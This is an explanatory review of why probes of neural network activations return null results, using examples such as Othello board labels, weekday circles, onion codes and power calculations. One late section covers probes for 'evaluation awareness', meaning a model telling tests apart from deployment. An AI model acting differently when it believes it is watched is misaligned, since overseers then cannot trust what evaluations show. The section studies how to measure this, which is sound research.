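# Null results from probing neural networks: how task design, probe design and sample size affect what is detected

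## What is a probe, and what counts as a null result?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The property might be the tense of a sentence, the position of a piece on a game board or the harmfulness of a request. If the probe predicts accurately on inputs it was not trained on, the internal activity contains information about the property. If it does no better than guessing, either the network does not encode the property or the measurement failed to detect it, and the score can be the same in both cases.

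A neural network computes in stages, called layers. A language model first splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then takes the vectors at all the token positions and computes new ones, so the vector at the last word of a sentence comes to depend on the words before it. The numbers the network computes are its activations. Researchers usually take them as one vector per layer and token position, so a ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model gives 320 vectors, each perhaps four thousand numbers long. Nobody decided in advance what any of these numbers would represent, but they may still encode quantities such as tense. Such a quantity is called an internal variable.

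### Building a probe

Belinkov's 2022 critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method in language research to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the internal states of a translation network, and Alain and Bengio applied the idea to computer vision. The main motive was that networks were opaque, so even when one translated well, researchers could not tell what grammar, if any, it had learned.

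A researcher first chooses a variable, gathers inputs that differ in it, and labels each input with its correct value. They then run the inputs through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activations at some layer and token position. They fit the probe on part of this data and score it on the rest, because a probe with enough weights can memorize its training labels. Finally, they compare the score with a baseline, which may be guessing or a simpler method that doesn't use the activations.

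A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes-or-no variable it has the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output p estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Fitting means finding the w and b that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this probe, with h from the last token of the sentence (generally a punctuation mark) and from either a single layer or all layers joined end to end. Other probes put a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. *Conditional probing* (2021) writes the set of functions that a probe may choose from, the probe family, into the definition of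 the experiment. That is sensible, since two families can give different scores on the same activations.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, tested whether probes could detect tense in sentence encoders, which are older networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector. Each probe had to tell from the vector whether the sentence's main verb was in the past or the present. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, using 100,000 to fit each probe and 10,000 to test it, with equal numbers of past and present. No target verb form appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

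| What the classifier received | Accuracy, past versus present |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority guess) | 50.0% |
| Length of the sentence | 56.5% |
| Which words occur in the sentence | 77.7% |
| Average of the word vectors | 89.1% |
| Output of untrained encoders | 78.2–89.2% |
| Output of trained encoders | 79.7–91.5% |

The averaged word vectors do well because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can usually predict it from the other verbs.

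The worst of the trained encoders scored 79.7% on tense. This is clearly better than guessing but worse than the averaged word vectors, even though the encoder received those same vectors as input. An untrained encoder of the same design scored 84.9%. Whether tense is "found" in this network depends on the baseline, so the definition of "decodable" must include one. A variable is decodable if a stated probe predicts it from activations better than a stated baseline does.

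### Decodable, represented, used

Saying that a variable can be decoded from a network's activations is a weak claim. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". Everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough probe could identify the object they are looking at from the retina's activity, even though the retina does not recognise objects. The same problem arises in neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) proves, under a mild assumption, that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If the tense can be determined from the sentence, an unlimited probe with unlimited data could also determine it from the activations.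 A report that such a variable is "absent" therefore holds only for the particular probe used.

The claim at the other end is that the network uses the variable, meaning that the variable helps cause the output. Ravichander and colleagues (cited in Ivanova and colleagues) trained probes that could decode a property injected at random into half of the inputs, even though it was irrelevant to the network's task. Evidence of use therefore has to come from an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect on the output.

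Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, did both for tense in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They fitted linear probes on 1,543 labelled sentences and tested them on 281 others. At the best layer, the probes separated past, present and future with the maximum F1 score of 1.0 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). The team then added a direction for the desired tense to the activations at every step while the model wrote a sentence freely. The sentence was intact and in the desired tense 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen. These were the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, and success was at most 73% when the model had to repeat or convert a given sentence. The team also judged success by running the finished sentence back through the model and applying the same kind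 of probe, so a flaw in the probes would weaken both the probing and the steering results. Even so, the intervention provides evidence of causal influence, which a probe score alone cannot.

Interventions can also miss variables that a network uses. If removing a variable from the activations leaves the output unchanged, the network may not use that variable, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a preprint survey).

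Philosophers disagree about whether a network *represents* any variable that can be decoded from it or only those it also uses. On informational theories, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. A successful probe then nearly settles whether the network represents the variable. Harding's 2023 criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines, also require that the system use the information to perform its task and that misrepresentation be possible. Under these criteria, a probe without an intervention cannot establish representation. The 2025 paper drops the requirement about misrepresentation.

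Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain scans in the early 2000s, more than a decade before anyone probed an artificial network. Ivanova and colleagues give a single definition that covers both practices. The researcher presents stimuli, records activity, fits a model that predicts a feature of the stimulus and tests it on new recordings. A researcher can read every activation of an artificial network exactly and rerun the network at will, whereas a scanner or a set of electrodes records a small and noisy part of what a brain does, over a limited number of trials. In both fields, a system may not use a feature that can be decoded from its activity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) quotes the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas on this point: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

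### When the probe finds nothing

A null result occurs when a test does not detect the variable by the criterion the researchers set. If the variable was present, the result is a false negative. False negatives are less likely when the measurement is more sensitive, meaning that the task, probe and final test together can detect a weaker signal.

Statistical power measures one part of sensitivity, the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For example, guessing gives 50% accuracy on a balanced tense task. With 100 test sentences and the customary 5% risk of a false positive, the probe's true accuracy has to be about 64% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that the probe does better than guessing. With 10,000 sentences, 51.4%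 is enough. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% would very probably count as a discovery in the larger study and most likely as a null result in the smaller one.

The minimum detectable effect in an experiment with a null result can be large. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a preprint on how AI agents recover from tool failures, lists six control experiments with null results. Their minimum detectable effects ranged from 17 to 23 percentage points, so the paper does not treat the conditions as equivalent. It studies behaviour rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to probing experiments.

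Power calculations assume that the instrument works. Researchers check this with a positive control, a signal that they know is present and measure in the same way. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an instrument that failed this check. It measured how much of one direction in activation space lies within the span of a set of others. At the token where the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct settles whether to refuse a request, directions known to concern moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47 when compared with other such directions. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. If known members of the group score below what chance can produce, a low score for a new direction is not evidence that it lies outside the group.

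An analysis can pass the check and still miss the variable in question, because the control signal may be much stronger. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports a physiological analysis that returned a null result although all its positive controls passed. Only a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

A null control repeats the analysis where no signal can exist, for example with the labels shuffled among the sentences. If the probe still beats the baseline, something other than the variable is producing the score.

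### Why most safeguards miss false negatives

| | Probe detects the variable | Probe does not detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Variable present** | Correct detection | False negative. Safeguards: positive controls, power calculations |
| **Variable absent** | False positive. Safeguards: null controls, random baselines, simple probes | Correct null result |

Most of the published safeguards belong in the lower left cell. Methodological disputes about probing began with scores that looked too good. Researchers found that probes could do well on the output of untrained networks, or could memorise labels assigned at random (the idea behind control tasks), and they developed safeguards against both. Low scores attracted less suspicion. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". But *Toward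 Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) notes that a probe may fail merely because it has too few parameters, and Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

These warnings have not yet led to standard procedures. The same survey by Barez and colleagues sets out six standards for probing studies: control-task baselines, the least expressive probe that suffices, causal tests, results for all layers, a clear distinction between encoding and causation, and stability across random seeds and data splits. The list includes neither a positive control nor a report of the smallest effect the study could have detected. Reporting every layer helps avoid missing information that is present only in some layers, but preferring the least expressive probe makes a study more likely to miss information that a simple probe can't decode.

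Lowering the risk of one error can raise the risk of the other. In the example with 100 test sentences, if the researchers accept a false alarm risk of 0.1% instead of 5%, their chance of detecting a probe with a true accuracy of 64% drops from about 80% to about 30%.

A method can also lose much of its power to detect a signal while its false positive rate stays low. *Excess Separability* (2026), a preprint on a probe-based method for detecting whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, tested this with planted signals. The method needs a baseline, which the analyst builds by splitting reference data on some surface feature. With a poorly chosen feature, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, but the false positive rate stayed at or below 0.050, so checking false positives alone would not have revealed the problem.

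Null controls also cannot recover a hypothesis that a study has already discarded. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses and found 40 at least directionally positive. About 27 of these survived a null control, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one. This is a proper way to check positive results, but it could not change the status of the roughly 70 hypotheses that came out negative.

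Suppose a probe for tense scores 50%. The activations may contain no information about tense. The probe may be the wrong kind, such as a weighted sum when the network encodes tense nonlinearly, or the labels may be wrong. The researcher may have recorded from a layer or token position that doesn't encode tense when another does. Computing tense may not help the network do the task, or the task may let simple features of the input predict tense so well that the probe can't improve on them. Or there may have been too few sentences to fit the probe or to distinguish its score from chance.

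## Can the probe or the label hide a variable that is there?

Both the probe and the label can hide a variable that is there. The best-documented case comes from a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. One team could barely read the board with linear probes. A year later, another team used linear probes on the same network and read up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. The main difference was how the two teams labelled the squares.

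In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's current colour may therefore differ from the colour it had when it was placed.

### The board that linear probes missed

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model's only task was to predict a legal next move from the list of squares played so far, without being given the rules, the colours or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because another version trained on games with only three of the four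 possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The team then tested whether the board could be read from the activations. For each square, they trained a probe to predict black, white or empty from the 512 activations at the latest move. They used both linear and two-layer probes. A two-layer probe computes many weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and takes a weighted sum of the results. The table gives the error rates in percent.

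| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, untrained network | Two-layer probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
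| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Guessing "empty" every time gives an error rate of about 53%. (A footnote in the paper puts it at 47%, but that is roughly the share of squares that are empty over a whole game, and so the rate at which the guess is right.)

The linear probes were only 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on one with random weights. At layer 7, switching to the two-layer probe reduced the error by 20.5 percentage points in the trained network but only 2.5 in the untrained one, so the improvement depended on what the network had learned, not just on the stronger probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board, but not linearly. If they had tried only linear probes, their result would have been weak, and a sceptic could easily have called it a null.

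### The same board with different labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the trained network with the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. With the colour labels, their linear probes reached 75.0% accuracy at the best layer and two-layer probes reached 98.7%. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6%.

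They also tested whether the network uses this encoding. They changed the state of one square in the activations by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they flipped a disc, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 with no intervention. Li and colleagues' more elaborate editing method, which follows the gradient of a two-layer probe, gave 0.12 errors.

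Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. Probe accuracy was 74.9–75.8% with colour labels and up to 99.5% with relative ones. They point out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. A network can therefore predict moves for both sides without representing the discs as black or white, the way people see them.

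### Why the colour label fails

Let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. For the disc on a given square, let m be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then mp.

| Whose turn (p) | Whose disc (m) | Colour (mp) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | mine, +1 | black, +1 |
| Black, +1 | yours, −1 | white, −1 |
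| White, −1 | mine, +1 | white, −1 |
| White, −1 | yours, −1 | black, +1 |

Suppose the network stores m and p, each along its own direction, and the four rows are equally common. Half of the discs with m = +1 are black and half are white, so m alone doesn't help predict colour, and neither does p. The covariances of mp with m and with p are both zero, because the average of mp × m is the average of p (since m² = 1), the average of mp × p is the average of m, and both m and p average zero.

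A linear probe computes a score am + bp + k. A weight on m that helps in two of the rows does equal harm in the other two. Standard fitting therefore sets a and b to zero, and the probe returns 50% for every disc, although m and p together fix the colour exactly. (A line can put three of the four rows on the correct side, which would give 75%, but logistic regression doesn't find it because zero weights give a lower loss.)

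The simplest repair is to use m as the label, because a linear probe then needs only a weight on m. A researcher who wants to keep the colour labels can split the data by turn. Colour equals m when Black is about to move and −m when White is. A linear probe works on either half, but the two probes have opposite weights, which cancel when the halves are pooled. Two-layer probes work without either repair because they can compute the product mp. For these values mp = |m + p| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value.

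The real probes scored about 75%, well above chance, mainly because of the empty squares. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and Nanda and colleagues could read it linearly with 98.9% accuracy as early as the first layer. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest at random would score 47% + 53%/2, or about 73.5%.

The remaining point or two probably comes from imbalance in real games. Each move flips some of the opponent's discs, so the player about to move tends to own fewer than half of the discs. The average of m is therefore below zero, and knowing whose turn it is helps slightly in predicting colour. In the original study the best linear probe scored 79.6%, so it got at least 61% of the colours right.

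### A careful baseline did not help

Garg (2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint titled *How High Is 0.6?*, remeasured both versions on the network that Li and colleagues had released. Garg took eight random positions from each of 1,000 new games and fitted one linear probe per square. For comparison, Garg gave the same kind of linear model only simple features of the move list, such as whether anyone had played on the square, which player had, and how long ago. These features describe the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

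| Input to the linear model | Accuracy, black/white/empty | Accuracy, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple move features | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both together | 0.767 | 0.989 |

With colour labels, the activations did worse than the move features and added nothing to them. Someone who tested only these labels (the left-hand column) would have concluded that the network encodes nothing about flipped discs, and the conclusion would have looked rigorous because the comparison is stricter than those in most published probing studies. With the other labels, the same activations added 18 points. The strict baseline protected against a false positive, but it could not prevent the false negative caused by a label in the wrong format.

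Garg's nonlinear probe, a small neural network, did detect the board under colour labels. It scored 0.892, against 0.80 for the best nonlinear model of the move features. It trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and scored well below the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues reported. With relative labels, a linear probe reached 0.986 on the same small sample, so changing the labels reduced the amount of data needed as well as allowing a simpler probe.

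The Othello studies suggest one way to look for a better label without already knowing what it is. If a two-layer probe clearly beats a linear one on the trained network but not on an untrained one, the label may combine variables that the network stores separately. It is then worth splitting the data by anything that might reverse the label's meaning, such as whose turn it is, who is speaking or whether the sentence contains a negation.

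Ordinary labelling mistakes also hide variables, though the effect is smaller. If a share e of the yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e). With 20% of the labels wrong, a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 56%, which is easy to mistake for chance in a small study.

### Circles and weekdays

Besides a product of two variables, a linear probe can also miss features that take up several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The researchers count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might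 fail this test, because one can treat them as two separate features. The weekday circle comes much closer to passing it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to solve problems like "two days after Monday".

Whether a linear probe misses a circle depends on what it is trained to predict. A linear probe that chooses among the seven days can identify every one, because each day's point on the circle is the furthest out in its own direction. But if the days are numbered from 1 to 7, a linear regression that predicts the number explains only 66% of the variance, even with a perfect, noiseless circle, because days 7 and 1 are neighbours on the circle but far apart on the number line. Changing the label fixes this problem too. A probe that predicts the sine and cosine of the day's angle recovers the day exactly. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they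 lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that one direction isn't enough to represent them.

Knowing the shape can also mislead. Because the days lie on a circle, a researcher might expect points between Monday and Tuesday to represent Monday evening, and Engels and colleagues did find that times of day shift the activations slightly towards the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring*, a preprint by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but the hour moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", did.

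The model still encoded the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle, mostly along one other direction. Pushing activations along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, while pushing along the part of the late-versus-early difference outside that plane changed it by one to two hours. A search for time of day confined to the plane would have found almost nothing, although the model encodes it clearly at right angles to the plane.

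Gupta and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found numbers encoded along a helix, and Feucht and colleagues (2026), who showed that a model may arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its computation. These are only examples so far, and nobody knows what share of a large model's variables have such shapes. Common methods are best at finding variables that don't have them.

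### A code that also defeats a two-layer probe

A stronger probe isn't always enough to find a variable that is there. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single vector as memory. Each network read up to nine random symbols and then had to repeat them. All of the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of sequences exactly.

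The team expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions in the memory vector. To test this, they trained a method that finds such directions and swaps their contents between two sequences. A swap counted as successful only if the network then produced exactly the predicted mixture of the two sequences. Swaps always succeeded in networks with 1,024 memory units and never in networks with 48 or 64. Searching for pairs of neighbouring symbols instead raised the success rate in these smaller networks to only 1%.

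The small networks store every symbol along the same directions, whatever its position, and mark the position by strength, with the first symbol at full strength and each later one weaker. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the outermost symbol before it can read the next. After the network outputs the first symbol, it receives that symbol back as input and subtracts it from memory, which leaves the second symbol outermost.

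A toy version shows why this hides a variable from a linear probe. Let two symbols x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the memory be the single number x₁ + 0.1x₂. Its possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. A linear probe for x₂ ends up splitting them at zero, which reads x₁ perfectly but gets x₂ right only half the time. Subtracting x₁ leaves 0.1x₂, which any probe can read.

In networks of 64 units, a linear probe and a multi-layer probe that tried to predict the whole sequence at once both failed. A probe that decoded one symbol at a time, subtracting each before decoding the next, recovered the sequence almost perfectly. Interventions based on the same idea changed the chosen symbol correctly 87% of the time. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without this feedback can't decode an onion code. This claim goes further than their evidence, because a large enough network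 could in principle do all nine subtractions in a single pass, even though their multi-layer probe didn't learn to.

The failed search for separate directions had a positive control, which is rare. The same search succeeded on networks of equal size that didn't receive their own output as input. The method could therefore find linear codes in networks that small, so the null result was evidence against a linear code in the original networks. Onion codes may still be limited to small recurrent networks. The researchers think language models could be under similar pressure because they have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions, but they haven't tested this.

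### How strong should a probe be?

After all this, the obvious advice is to use a stronger probe. Much of the probing literature recommends the opposite, for a good reason.

A strong probe can learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Take a probe for parts of speech, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. To build its control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the data accordingly. If "walk" happens to draw "adverb", it is an adverb wherever it occurs, in the training data and in the test data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows these steps and explains the worry behind them: a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without reading anything about grammar. A probe that does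 well on the random labels must be memorising words. As Barez and colleagues give the formula,

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones on parts of speech, at similar accuracy. This gave researchers a reason to prefer simple probes, and versions of the control are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, trains probes to identify which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning let it recover the answer when copied into another run. Because earlier states succeed more often, a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and refits the probe. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by averages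 of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that choosing a weak probe on purpose makes no sense if the aim is to measure information. The information that activations carry about a variable is the uncertainty about the labels beforehand minus the uncertainty left once the activations are known. No probe can do better than the uncertainty that is really left, so every probe gives an underestimate:

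information ≥ entropy of the labels − the probe's average log loss.

A balanced two-colour label has an entropy of 1 bit. In the idealised Othello example, the linear probe's loss is also 1 bit, so its estimate is zero, although the true value is 1 bit. The best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate, so on this view one should always use it.

But this argument faces the problem of decoding from the retina, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in their own terms. A network computes its activations from its input, so by the data-processing inequality the activations can't hold more information about a variable than the input does. In Othello, a perfect probe could replay the game from the list of moves and score 100% without the network's activations.

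A researcher who uses only linear probes will seldom mistake the probe's computation for the network's, but will miss the colour of pieces in Othello. The strongest available probe will detect colour, but it might also detect many variables that the network never computed.

A good probe can have low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out a property through a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points less than on real part-of-speech labels. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite ranking. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about the random labels. Each random label depends on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so a high control score may partly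 reflect what the network encodes.

Refusing to run the stronger probe would have guaranteed missing the variable, but its result needs to be compared with that of a probe of the same strength. Li and colleagues also ran their two-layer probe on an untrained network, where it failed, which is good evidence that the probe couldn't replay the game by itself. This check isn't conclusive, since a trained network might pass on the list of moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use than the one random weights produce. Garg's nonlinear model of the move features partly addresses that possibility.

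### Counting the cost of reading a variable

Another approach is to measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels with a probe, instead of whether the probe succeeds. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as sending a message. Two people both have the activations, and one has to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed, both fit the same probe to it, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They then refit the probe and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits to send, so good predictions take few bits and confident mistakes take many.

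The total number of bits reflects both how accurate the probe becomes and how many examples it needs to get there. Without compression, 10,000 balanced yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits. If the labels follow a control task with 1,000 different words, the label for the first occurrence of each word takes about one bit, since nothing earlier could predict it, and the total can't fall much below 1,000 bits however strong the probe is. If the activations encode a property plainly, each label takes few bits once the probe has found the pattern. Memorisation therefore worsens the score even when strong probes are allowed, which is probably why Garg groups the method with control tasks as a way to limit probe capacity.

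Measuring a probe's result in bits helps with false negatives because it can distinguish a variable that is hard to read from one that is absent. Colour in Othello would count as hard to read. Garg's small sample suggests that a nonlinear probe needs many more examples to learn colour than to learn "mine" and "yours". Colour would therefore take more bits to encode, but fewer than if the activations contained nothing about it.

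Bayesian probing also penalises a probe for flexibility that the data don't require. It averages the probability of the labels over all the probe weights that a prior distribution allows, instead of using only the best set. A very flexible probe spreads probability over many possible labellings, so it gives less to any one of them. The logarithm of the averaged probability equals the sum of the log-probabilities from predicting each label in turn from the earlier ones, so the Bayesian score is itself a message length with the sign reversed.

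Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, use this view to avoid the consequence of the data-processing inequality. The inequality assumes an observer who already knows the true relation between activations and labels. Processing can add information for an observer who has to learn that relation from limited data. For example, someone with a few thousand examples will learn the state of a square much sooner from activations that represent m explicitly than from a list of moves.

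With either method, researchers still have to choose which probes to try. When m and p are stored separately and their four combinations are equally common, a linear probe never learns to predict colour, so each label takes a full bit to encode, however long the message gets. A study that computes message lengths only for linear probes would find no compression and fail to detect the board, as happened with the accuracy score.

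## Can the measurement be taken in the wrong place?

Even with a suitable probe and label, a researcher will find nothing if they record the wrong activations. Every recording comes from particular layers, token positions and prompt wordings, and a variable may be easy to decode in one place but undetectable in another. Interventions have the same problem, because the researcher has to choose what to change, where to change it and which output to measure.

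### Layers that seem to lose information

Earlier comparisons of layers suggested that part-of-speech information fades in a language model's later layers. *Conditional probing* traced part of this fading to the way researchers had used their baseline, a probe that sees only each word's own vector, without its context. They had subtracted one score from the other:

usual comparison = score(activations) − score(word vectors)

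Suppose that 90% of the words in a text have their most common part of speech, and that a late layer keeps information only about the other 10%. A probe on the word vectors gets 90% right. A probe on the layer has to guess at all the ordinary words, so it scores far lower and the comparison comes out negative. Yet the layer holds exactly the part that the network had to work out from context. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both inputs:

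conditional comparison = score(word vectors and activations together) − score(word vectors)

In the example, the two inputs together could reach 100%, so the layer gets credit for 10 points. The team applied both comparisons to ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. They measured scores as the reduction in a linear probe's log loss, in bits.

| Property | Usual, layer 1 | Usual, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
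|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 classes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 has a fifth less part-of-speech information than layer 1 by the usual comparison, but about a tenth less by the conditional one. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack stayed readable much deeper into the network, and only the information they already supply faded. The trend for named entities and sentiment was the same with both methods, so some apparent losses are real, at least for a linear probe.

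A researcher should therefore run the conditional comparison before claiming that a layer has dropped a variable. The comparison can't make up for a badly chosen label, though. Garg's Othello test combined the activations with the move features in this way, and with colour labels the activations still added nothing.

### One question in 36 wordings

Some researchers look for "evaluation awareness", meaning activity in a model that distinguishes a test from ordinary use. They average the model's activations over prompts that announce a test, then subtract the average over prompts that describe ordinary deployment. The difference is a direction in activation space that serves as a linear probe. In an unreviewed single-author preprint, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) asked how much this direction depends on the wording of the prompts.

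Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing deployment, which makes 36 pairs, and wrapped each around identical task text. Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions built from different pairs had a cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the directions from different pairs share something, but each mostly reflects its particular wording.

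A probe aimed 68 degrees away from the best direction can lose most of its signal. If the two kinds of prompt differ along one direction and the noise is equal in all directions, the misaligned probe picks up 0.375 of the separation. An AUROC of 0.92 would then fall to 0.70. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing.) Real noise varies greatly with direction, and Noël didn't measure how well a probe built on one wording works on activations from another.

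Noël did measure how well all 36 directions transfer to one separate set of 400 labelled prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, one way of announcing a test gave an AUROC of about 0.72 when Noël contrasted it with an agent partway through a job, and 0.63 when the contrast was a model answering an application's requests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores rose with model size for 21 of the 36 wordings and fell for the other 15. The correlations between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes the results of two published studies with opposite conclusions. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends for individual wordings largely held when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test prompts, and both rising and falling trends appeared again in two other model series.

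The format of a prompt can affect whether a score counts as a null result. One published score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model was 0.211 (AUROC minus 0.5). The study's released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which had produced the score. Noël built a null control by randomly reversing the labels within each pair of contrasting prompts. The published score was 2.07 standard deviations above the control's average in one format and 0.18 above it in the other.

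More test items won't fix this. Noël estimated that one wording ranks the models with a reliability of 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would rise to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited wordings. These figures rest on the same four models, so their exact size means little, but they do suggest that adding wordings is a better use of effort. Noël recommends reporting the score for every wording, and estimates that a fair comparison of models needs about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores imply.

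Picking the best layer doesn't solve the problem either. When Noël resampled the items, the best-scoring layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in the worst case across 83%. A simple classifier that only counts words also separates the test set's two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high score on this set is weak evidence of evaluation awareness, and a low score may only mean that a direction misses the surface differences between the classes.

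### A token where known signals disappear

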